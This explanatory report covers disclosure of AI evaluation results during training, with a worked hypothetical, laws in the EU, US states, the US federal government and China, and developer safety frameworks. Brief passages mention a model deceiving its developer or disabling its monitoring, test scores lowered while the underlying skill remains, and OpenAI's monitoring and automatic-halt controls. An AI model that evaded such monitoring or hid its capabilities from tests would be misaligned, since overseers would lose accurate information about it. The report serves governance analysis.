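# Disclosing evaluation results to AI developers and regulators while a model is still in training

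## What is disclosed, when in a training run, and to whom

Companies that build large AI models run many evaluations on unfinished versions, weeks or months before release. These evaluations measure capability (what a model can do, such as find security flaws in software) and propensity (what it tends to do, such as deceive the people who supervise it). Interim disclosure means giving the results to someone while the developer can still change or stop the training.

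Supporters expect developers to fix problems sooner if they get evaluation results during training. A developer that learns in March that its model can nearly carry out a cyberattack unaided has options that it will not have after a launch in June. But the developer might carry on unchanged, train the model to do better on the test without making it any safer, or speed up because it fears a rival. Governments and companies have started to write interim testing into rules and policies. No published controlled study appears to have measured whether receiving the results changes what developers do, so the evidence has to be indirect.

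### The stages of a run

A training run is the whole process that produces a model. It starts with pre-training, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to reduce its errors on enormous amounts of text and other data. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on selected examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good outputs and penalties for bad ones. Staff often use the model inside the company before customers get it, which counts as internal deployment.

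The stages overlap in practice, because developers typically go back and forth between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually exact timetable for a model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes far more about its models than commercial companies do. About 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Pre-training took about 47 days, including two short final stages that used more specialised data and longer documents. Post-training took about nine, much of it spent trying alternatives. For fine-tuning alone, the team ran four versions side by side for 36 hours, then spent about 12 more hours evaluating, merging and confirming checkpoints. A frontier company's run is much larger and may divide its time between the stages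 quite differently.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at one point in the training run. If it also holds the state of the training algorithm, engineers can resume from it after a crash, or go back to it and train the model differently. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), for example, restarted training from the checkpoint that the Allen Institute had saved at step 1,907,359 of a small model, OLMo 2 1B. The institute's own recipe for the repeated stage included 27 evaluations that ran automatically inside the training loop, but the paper switched them off. So testing during training is routine, and much of it has nothing to do with danger.

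Different tests make sense at different stages of training. A base model can answer multiple-choice questions about biology, but testing whether it can break into a simulated network over several hours means little until post-training has taught it to follow instructions and use tools. Tests of propensity also tend to come later, once the model's behaviour is fairly settled. Internal use adds information that prepared tests may miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that appeared only when staff used a long-running model, after which the company paused access and built new evaluations.

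Scores also change unevenly during a run. *How2Everything* (2026) tested successive checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on how-to procedures collected from the web. The model scored 0.09 near the start of pre-training and 10.43 at its end, then 22.29 after the specialised stage that followed and 27.36 after post-training. The score at the end of pre-training would therefore have understated the finished model's score by more than half. The 1-billion-parameter version fell slightly in post-training, from 6.39 to 5.96.

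### Notice before training and tests before release

Advance notice is one of two practices that are easy to confuse with interim disclosure. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) lists what a company could tell the public or its government before a large run begins: the expected dates, the computing power, a description of the data, the capability level it expects, who will test the model and for how long, and how the company will monitor the model during training. These are all forecasts or plans. They include no test results because there is no model to test yet.

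The other is testing a finished model before release. At that point the developer can add safeguards, limit access or hold the model back. It can in principle also return to training, though it has already spent most of the money. The boundary is blurry because training can continue after a release. Ettinger and colleagues continued their best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days after the first release and released the result as a new version. A disclosure counts as mid-training if the recipient gets the result in time to affect the run that produced it. Publishing checkpoints afterwards does not qualify. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), for example, accompanies weights from every major training stage of a finished model, which helps researchers but comes too late to affect that run.

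### Where the idea came from

Engineers have long tested models during training to see whether the training works. The proposal to use such tests to govern dangerous capabilities owes much to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), whose 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They wanted developers to evaluate weaker models before a large run, forecast what the large model would do, and repeat the evaluations at regular intervals while it trained. After a worrying result, the developer could study the cause, change the data or training method, or train a smaller model. A sufficiently worrying result should delay or pause the run. They also advised companies to have other useful work ready for chips left idle by a pause, and to avoid promising customers and investors a launch date.

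They did not leave everything to the end, because a late test can miss what an earlier model could do. A model that has gone through safety fine-tuning may refuse a dangerous request that its base model would have answered. The OLMo scores show the opposite error, where an early test understates what the finished model can do. A single test, even a well-timed one, does not solve either problem.

Shevlane and colleagues also noted that reporting could backfire. A rival that learns of a strong result may rush its own launch, and a published result may draw attention to a new weapon. Developers may also train models to pass the tests. They therefore suggested that companies promptly tell each other about unexpected alignment problems, report dangerous capabilities only when they cross a high threshold, and withhold further detail until deployment. Their paper is about what developers ought to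 do and has no data on how they respond.

A year later, at the international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Zhipu.ai, promised to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training". The text, recorded in AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also commits them to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to monitor how close a model comes to crossing one. If they cannot publish some details, they are to share them with trusted actors, including their home governments, again "as appropriate". The commitments are voluntary and set no testing interval or deadline for reporting scores to a government.

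### What a result contains and who can use it

A recipient may get only a verdict, such as "below the threshold", a score, or the full record of what the model did and how hard the testers tried to bring out its abilities. The verdict alone is the least useful during training because it doesn't change until the model has crossed the threshold, so it gives no advance warning. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) discusses evaluations that show how near a model is to a threshold as well as whether it has crossed it.

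The training team can do the most to change the model itself. It can remove data, change what reinforcement learning rewards, or return to an earlier checkpoint and branch from there. Company leaders control the budget, the launch date, security for the weights, staff access, and whether the run continues. Outside evaluators can't make any of these decisions, but they can check whether the result is right and whether the proposed fix works. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four such groups would work inside the company.

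A regulator's options depend on the law. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketched a sequence of growing powers: receiving notice of a run, approving it in advance, halting runs that break the rules, and requiring more tests or further post-training before release. A regulator with none of these powers can still question the company and warn the agencies that would have to deal with an attack. Rival developers can change only their own runs. They may avoid a training method that went wrong elsewhere, or they may speed up their work. The public can put pressure on a company or a legislature, but this usually takes longer than a training run.

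### An invented run with four checkpoints

Suppose a company plans a 90-day training run and tests each of four checkpoints on 100 hacking tasks. Its policy sets a threshold of 60 solved tasks. If a checkpoint exceeds that threshold, training may continue only with much stronger protection against theft and misuse.

| Checkpoint | Day | Point in the run | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | End of pre-training | 12 |
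| 2 | 70 | End of fine-tuning | 31 |
| 3 | 82 | During reinforcement learning | 55 |
| 4 | 90 | Planned end | Not yet known |

On day 82 the model is formally below the 60% threshold. But its score rose 24 points in 12 days, and at that pace of two points a day it would pass 60% in two and a half days and reach 71% by day 90. Its true success rate could also already be above 60%. If the 100 tasks are a random sample of similar ones, the standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 100), or about five percentage points.

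If only the training team knows, the response will probably be technical. The engineers might take the hacking tasks out of reinforcement learning, or go back to the day-70 checkpoint and lose 12 days of work. They might also teach the model to refuse questions that look like the test, which would lower the score without removing the skill. Or they might keep going, since 55 is under 60 and their job is to finish by day 90. Someone outside the team who saw only a final score of, say, 50 couldn't tell which of these the engineers had chosen.

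Once the leaders know, the company can take steps that the engineers could not take alone. It can move the launch, pay for a second team to repeat the test, lock down the weights before the score reaches 60, or halt the run. It can also decide that a competitor's launch next week matters more. The leaders' options depend on what the threshold triggers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes OpenAI's policy as requiring safeguards against misuse before deployment at one capability level, and safeguards during development only at a higher one. Under a rule that applies only to deployment, the leaders could let the run finish and deal with the problem afterwards.

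If a regulator also receives the score on day 82, it can order a pause or demand the stronger protection at once, provided it has the power. Without that power, it can still ask what the company intends to do by day 85, and the company's leaders must then decide knowing that there is an official record of the score of 55. That may make them more careful, but it may also persuade them to test less often next time or to schedule the test for day 90. Their response depends on how the company weighs delay, embarrassment and the chance of an accident.

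### What would count as evidence

The effect of a disclosure is the difference between what the developer did after the recipient got the result and what the same developer would have done, in the same circumstances, if the recipient had not gotten it. Only the first can be observed. Suppose the leaders do pause for ten days and the finished model solves 52 tasks. The disclosure may not have caused either outcome, because the engineers might have dropped the hacking tasks anyway, or a hardware fault might have stopped the run for the same ten days.

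The comparison also has to match the question. Comparing a run with the test to a run without it shows whether testing matters. Finding out whether telling the regulator matters requires two runs in which the company's staff test the model and know the score, but the regulator is told in only one. If the engineers would have changed the rewards as soon as they saw a score of 55, the regulator's contribution is only whatever happened beyond that change.

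Researchers can easily restart a model from a checkpoint, change one ingredient and compare the outcomes, but they cannot rerun a company's decision as if its leaders had never seen a result. The closest thing to an experiment would be a developer with many training runs that chose at random which results its leaders saw, or a disclosure rule that took effect at similar companies at different times. A dated plan written before the result arrives is a weaker but more practical substitute. The advance notice that Belfield proposes could serve as such a plan, because it would record when the company meant to finish and how capable it expected the model to be.

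Public records rarely include even that. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders know little about how most advanced models are developed and evaluated, especially those used internally. There are also few cases to compare. Belfield estimated in 2024 that only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. The record probably overrepresents pauses, because a company that pauses has a reason to announce it, while one that saw a 55 and kept training has little reason to say so.

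Even a frank announcement may not show how much an interim result influenced a developer's decision. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning and a hold on its largest planned run. Its reasons included preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might meet the company's critical threshold for cybersecurity, a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, and rapid progress in OpenAI's own research. To estimate how much the evidence about Astra mattered, an outsider would need to know what OpenAI had planned before that evidence came in, and whether the incident alone would have led to the same pause.

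## What laws and government agreements require before a model is finished

Outsiders could judge a pause like OpenAI's much more easily if a law made developers file their plans and interim results. As of December 2026, the main AI laws don't require this. The European Union, three US states and China regulate how developers test or report on large models, and the US federal government has a voluntary programme, but none of them routinely requires developers to hand over an unfinished model's evaluation results. Depending on where they operate, developers do have to give notice of very large training runs, summarise the risks of using their models inside the company, and report serious incidents.

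### The European Union

The EU's AI Act (2024) puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. Article 51 presumes that a model is in this class once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Under Article 52, the company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this threshold or of learning that it will. Companies allocate computing power well in advance, so the notice can fall due before training ends. The notice concerns computing power and does not have to include test scores, though the company may add arguments that its model is not dangerous.

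The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, covers testing during training. The Code is voluntary, and companies sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Each signatory writes a safety framework that sets "trigger points" for lighter evaluations over the model's life. These can be based on training compute, stage of development or elapsed time, so a company might promise to test the model's hacking ability each time the compute doubles. The company can keep the results to itself until it submits a Model Report to the Commission's AI Office, due by the time the model goes on the EU market. A company acting in good faith can send an interim report and take up to 15 more business days to submit the full one.

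The Model Report must also describe how the company has used the model, including "its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), who quote this passage from the Code in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that the Code does not specify what information about internal use the company should give.

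A company has less to file for a model it uses only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the EU rules with three American laws and bills. It finds that in Europe, the main document for a purely internal system is the company's high-level framework, because the detailed Model Report is due only when a model goes on the market. Companies must reassess a model when its capabilities change materially, but they decide for themselves what counts as material. They must still report serious incidents throughout the model's life.

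These obligations took effect on 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Act has also allowed the Commission to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market in August 2025 into compliance. Enforcement began only four months ago, so it is too early to tell how companies behave under it.

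In the hypothetical run with four checkpoints, the Commission would know by day 82 that the run existed and might have a framework listing the tests the company planned to use. It would not know that the model had solved 55 hacking tasks unless it asked.

### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws rely on periodic summaries. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it begins training a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. The law can therefore apply to a company months before it has a product to sell. The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

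A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models every three months, or on another "reasonable" schedule that it gives the office in writing. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* directs companies to a confidential portal for the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law.

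The state could learn of an interim result from these summaries, but only if staff are already using the model and the company has assessed the risk of that use. No summary is due for a checkpoint that engineers only test. Kwon and Casper note that even when a summary is due, the office doesn't receive the underlying evaluation data and can't independently check what the company wrote.

When a large developer deploys a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, except when access is given mainly for development or evaluation. A company can therefore send a checkpoint to an outside testing group without having to publish the report.

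Companies must report incidents sooner, within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law lists four kinds of incident: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. A high score on a test of dangerous capabilities is not an incident. Deception counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. A company might therefore have to report that a model in training disabled its monitoring during ordinary work, but not that it did so in a test built to provoke that behaviour.

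California's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation. According to a bill analysis for the California Assembly, amendments cut this from $10 million and limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. The $1 million maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the law's revenue threshold and 0.01% for a company with revenue of $10 billion. A fine of this size is unlikely to persuade a company to file a report that could delay a launch, though a public lawsuit could cost it more.

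In California, employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents may also report concerns to the attorney general or a federal authority, and their company may not stop or punish them. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. An engineer who saw leaders ignore alarming test results from a checkpoint could in principle report them the same day. No other part of the law could get results to the state as quickly, but this route depends on one person's judgement and courage, so it is hardly a system of interim disclosure.

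New York's law is stricter than California's in several places. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendment to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's thresholds and three-monthly summaries, but a company that wants a different schedule needs the agreement of a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. For an incident on day 82 of the invented run, the deadline would be day 85 in New York and day 97 in California, a week after the planned end of training.

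A large developer also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement. This applies during training, but the statement covers the company's name, offices, owners and contacts, not what the model can do. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day. Other violations carry penalties of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. The new office may also consider additional reporting requirements, so New York might be able to ask for interim results later without a new statute.

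Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, Capitol News Illinois). Large developers must send the state's emergency management agency summaries of internal-use risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). They must also report critical safety incidents to the agency and the attorney general within 72 hours, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same maximum penalties as New York's, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

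From 1 January 2028, large developers must also hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance. Neither California nor New York requires this. An annual audit is too slow to affect a 90-day training run while it is under way, but expecting one may have an effect, because an engineer who knows that an auditor will read the test records has a reason to keep them properly. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2005 finding by Vinten and colleagues that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. The finding is only suggestive here, because it concerns employees in general, while a company's leaders decide what happens after a bad result.

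### The United States federal government

The United States has come closest to requiring companies to report during training with President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. It told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies about their ongoing or planned training of powerful models, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The order set a provisional reporting threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have made companies report each quarter on activities under way or planned for the next six months, then answer the bureau's questions within 30 days.

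A regulator with those powers might have learned that a training run was in progress and how the model had done in tests. But the order referred to the results of "developed" models, so it was unclear whether a checkpoint counted. The rule was still only a proposal when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so there is no record of how companies would have responded. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* describes the revocation as a signal of a lighter approach.

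Trump's own order, number 14409, followed on 2 June 2026. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told several agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with three elements:

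- Developers can ask the government whether a model "under development" meets the definition.
- They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
- They can work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The order also tells the agencies to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so the government could disclose interim results to a company that submits a checkpoint, such as a finding by the NSA that the model is dangerous. But the order does not specify how early a company should ask for an assessment, what it must do with the result, or whether it will receive a score or only a verdict. It sets no penalty for staying out, and states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing. An earlier draft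 had asked for up to 90 days of review, and industry representatives objected that this would slow releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026). The government might have received some models before post-training had finished if the review period were still 90 days, but with 30 days it will more often receive models that are nearly complete.

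The framework might settle these questions, but it is secret. The White House finished it by the August deadline and began talks on next steps (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that it was still unpublished, and The Information reported in November that the administration was still withholding information about it (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

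Secrecy makes it harder for a company to train a model to pass the test, and it stops attackers from learning exactly what the government considers dangerous. Those reasons apply to the test questions and perhaps the threshold, but much less to the procedure, such as when a company should submit a model and how soon it will get an answer.

Companies do not all have the same access to the review framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that open-source developers had largely missed out on the preview given to big companies, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the document published. A large company that knows the procedure can plan its testing around it, while a smaller one may discover late that its model needs a month of review.

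The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the role of the NSA, whose director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the agency's test is poor, outside experts have no way to notice. The federation wants government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to act as independent assessors, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish the criteria for trusted partners. An outside assessment would make a government verdict more credible to a developer deciding whether to change a training run, but it would also take more time.

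### China

China's main national rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China around the time of launch. If a provider refuses to correct violations, authorities can order it to suspend the service. The measures exempt research and development not offered to the public, so they create no duty to report test results during training. Authorities can still ask for these results informally, and outsiders might not know.

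### What a company could share before it starts

Advance notice would make interim results easier to interpret. Belfield argues that the expected dates, computing power, data and capability level of a run should roughly fit together, because larger runs tend to produce more capable models in fairly predictable ways. If a company forecasts a modest model but reserves an enormous amount of computing power, a government has grounds to ask why. The government can also compare a checkpoint's results with the forecast. A score of 55 would be much more surprising if the company had predicted 20 than if it had predicted 50.

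Beyond the items already described, Belfield's list includes the location, owner, energy source and total capacity of the computing cluster, and the steps that protect it from theft and sabotage. Governments could use the notice to prepare their own testers, warn their cybersecurity agencies, and plan for the effects of a release on schools or employment. The paper takes up three objections:

- **Burden:** Companies might find the paperwork costly. Belfield replies that they already hold all the information, and that writing it up would cost a small fraction of the run. This is convincing for dates and computing power. It would be less so for interim results, because a good evaluation takes staff and computing time that the company might otherwise spend on training.
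- **Security:** Details of a cluster or its defences could help a thief or saboteur. Belfield would have the company tell the public only that its security meets its commitments, and give the government the specifics, such as where it stands on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. The location may be hard to hide anyway, since satellites can spot gas turbines beside a very large data centre.
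- **Trade secrecy:** Rivals could estimate a company's costs and launch date, then hurry to beat it. Belfield suggests sharing sensitive details only with governments, and notes that publishing information or giving it to a government should raise fewer competition-law problems than passing it privately to competitors.

The reply on trade secrecy is the least complete. For dates, computing power, data and expected capability, Belfield concludes that the benefits and drawbacks "must be weighed against each other", without saying which usually prevail. Giving the information only to governments reduces the risk of a race, but the public can then no longer hold the company to its forecast. Publishing the information after a delay might preserve some of the protection against a race and some of the public accountability. Charnock and colleagues propose a delay for details about how a model relates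 to a company's other models, which auditors and regulators would get immediately and the public a little later.

### Release dates or fixed intervals

Most laws require detailed results at release, which has practical advantages. Everyone can see a launch, so a regulator needs no inside knowledge to notice a missing report. At launch, companies already publish system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards. The report also describes the version customers will use.

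But launches are rushed, so if a company can't release a model until it has finished a report, its leaders will press staff to finish on time, even if the work suffers. The safety researchers whose judgement the report is supposed to convey will often be under the most pressure.

Several risks also arise before release. A thief can steal the weights from the training cluster. A model with access to the company's code can damage it or interfere with the training of its successor. Kwon and Casper add that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and give them permissions no customer would get. They contrast this with older industries in the United States, where nuclear inspectors work on site and drug companies submit trial protocols and results to the regulator before and during testing. A company can also keep its strongest model in-house for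 a long time, and it has one more reason to do so if the heaviest duties begin at release.

Reporting at fixed intervals avoids some of these problems. A company that reports every three months, regardless of its launches, can work at a steadier pace and cover models it never releases. But three months is long compared with the late stages of a training run. In the invented example, training ends only eight days after the worrying score. If reports are due every 91 days, on dates unrelated to the run, the chance that one is due in those eight days is 8/91, or about 9%. With monthly reports the chance is about 27%, and with weekly reports one would always be due in time. The day-60 result is more likely to be reported before training ends, with a chance of about 33% under quarterly reporting, but a score of 12 tasks solved would not cause concern.

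Quarterly reporting therefore relies mainly on the last model as evidence about the next. This is reasonable if capabilities grow slowly and companies keep protections strong enough for whatever they might train in the next several months. It works badly if scores can jump as fast as they did in the invented run. A company could also run its most revealing test just after a reporting date and have almost three months before anyone outside saw a summary.

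Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies report scores for internal models at each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. The scores would come from public tests such as RE-Bench, which measures AI research engineering, and SWE-Bench Pro, which measures software engineering. They acknowledge that these tests are hard to run reliably and may soon be too easy for the best models. The rule would also need a definition of a major update, and Kwon and Casper warn that companies can modify internal systems continuously, without distinct versions. Requiring a report before any internal use would catch more risks in advance, but it would move the rush to an earlier date, and companies would resist disclosing unannounced models.

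For a result like the one on day 82, the most useful rule would probably be a short reporting deadline that starts when a score comes within some set distance of a threshold. New York already requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, but no law in the table below sets a deadline like this for test scores. A company could avoid triggering the deadline by testing less often or less thoroughly, so the rule would also need a minimum testing schedule.

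The table leaves out Illinois's annual audit, which follows the calendar.

| When it applies | Duty | Where | Does it include test results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **During training** | Notice of crossing 10²⁵ operations | EU | No |
| | Evaluations at the company's own trigger points | EU, for Code signatories | Yes, but they can stay in the company |
| | Statement of identity and ownership | New York, from 2027 | No |
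| | Three-monthly summary, if the company has assessed internal-use risk | California; New York and Illinois from 2027 | Summary of the assessment only |
| | Report of a serious incident | EU and California; New York and Illinois from 2027 | Only if relevant to the incident |
| | Voluntary request for a government assessment | US federal | Shared with the developer "as appropriate" |
| **At or near release** | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days | US federal | Details secret |
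| | Model Report | EU, for Code signatories | Yes, to the AI Office |
| | Public transparency report | California; New York from 2027 | Summaries |
| | Security assessment and algorithm filing | China, for some public services | Yes, on the service |

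## What developers promise to test during training and whom they tell

No law requires companies to routinely disclose a checkpoint's scores, so who hears about a worrying result depends mostly on company policy. The first such policies set fixed testing intervals. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since given themselves more freedom over timing, and OpenAI has added detailed rules on when a reinforcement-learning run may continue. Companies have also started to let outsiders examine models during training, though so far the companies largely decide what the outsiders see and whom they may tell.

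### Fixed intervals and what replaced them

The early policies tied testing to "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method gets the same result from half the computing power, effective compute has doubled. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase, including during a training run, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. In its first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, OpenAI promised to test whenever effective compute more than doubled. In its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, Google DeepMind said it aimed to test after every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

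Suppose the invented 90-day run uses ten times the effective compute of the last model the company tested, and spends nearly all of it at a steady rate over the 60 days of pre-training. The compute rules would then have required these tests:

| Policy | Increase that triggers a test | Day of the test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2× | 12, 24 and 48 |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4× | 24 |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6× | 36 |

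All of these tests come before fine-tuning starts, so none would catch the jump from 31 to 55 hacking tasks between days 70 and 82. A three-month rule would catch it only if a test fell due then. A company could count post-training gains as extra effective compute, but it would have to test the model to measure them.

In October 2024, Anthropic loosened its testing schedule to require a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. Version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, relies on risk reports every three to six months. In 2025, OpenAI dropped its rule of testing at every doubling of effective compute. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses "early warning evaluations", with an alert threshold set low enough to trigger before a model could reach a dangerous level between tests.

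An alert threshold suits a fast-moving run better than a compute multiple, provided the company sets it below the worrying score by at least as much as the score can rise between tests. If the score rises two points a day and tests are 12 days apart, that margin is 24 points, so a company worried about a score of 60 would need an alert at 36. The day-70 score of 31 would fall just short of the alert, and the day-82 score would trigger it.

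Before the intervals were removed, any outsider who knew the size of a training run could estimate when the test for a fourfold increase was due and ask to see it. If the company chooses the timing, outsiders can't tell whether it skipped a test or never needed one.

### Who decides inside the company

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company, recommends safeguards. Senior leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. The framework has two capability levels. Models at "High" need safeguards before deployment, and models at "Critical" also need them during development. In August 2026, OpenAI applied its strictest security requirements to all work on its Astra models because they might have reached Critical in cybersecurity.

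OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet California and EU law, has a narrower scope. It covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, for the risk that a model gets around oversight, some that it has deployed internally. It generally wouldn't cover a checkpoint that engineers are only testing. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting its main safety framework in August because most of the text dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

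Anthropic's early policy promised to pause training if the company's safeguards could not keep up with a model's capabilities. Version 3.0 replaced this with a promise that depends partly on how far ahead of its competitors Anthropic is. Anthropic told Axios that its commitment to safe scaling hadn't changed, and that its guardrails prevent the behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is the most explicit about telling a government. It says the company "aims" to share information with the authorities if a model reaches a dangerous capability level and poses a material risk to public safety that the company has not dealt with.

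The current frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI give the companies discretion over external testing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic and Google DeepMind as committing to external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI "when available and feasible". Similarly, the *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry association Frontier Model Forum, lets developers bring in assessors when tests are most likely to produce meaningful results, which could be during training or the week before launch.

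### OpenAI's rules for continuing a run

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for models still in training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the run is acceptably safe. OpenAI treats that as an aspiration because the way new abilities emerge in AI models makes them harder to reason about than aircraft or nuclear plants. The company was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report that describes the procedure in detail.

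The documentation has to cover how the team keeps training from rewarding bad behaviour and how it contains and monitors the model. A colleague then writes a dissenting report, identifying flaws in the argument and giving a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team must respond. Next, senior leaders, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. The Safety and Security Committee can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it. If someone finds a problem that might invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, the company must activate a plan to pause every affected run.

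Individual vetoes make a stop much more likely than a majority vote would. If each of three leaders had an independent 20% chance of objecting, at least one would object 49% of the time, while a majority would object only 10% of the time. Real leaders are less independent because they work for the same chief executive and see the same launch schedule. OpenAI tries to counter these shared pressures by making the leader of a run directly responsible for its safety case and including safety in performance reviews.

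The run stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, so a pause no longer depends on a leader's willingness to object. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes an earlier version of the rule, which gave the monitoring system 30 minutes to alert staff after detecting suspicious activity, and staff another 30 to show that it was a false alarm. By November, OpenAI was training frontier models without internet access and could halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). These systems react to what a model does, such as reaching the internet, so a score of 55 on a scheduled hacking test would not necessarily trigger them. The score would affect the run mainly through the safety case and the people who review it.

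The guidelines also set out who hears about a serious misalignment incident. Staff get regular updates during the investigation and can request the raw records. Affected third parties hear about it as soon as possible. The public gets the findings once the investigation is over, which will usually be too late for most outsiders to influence the training run.

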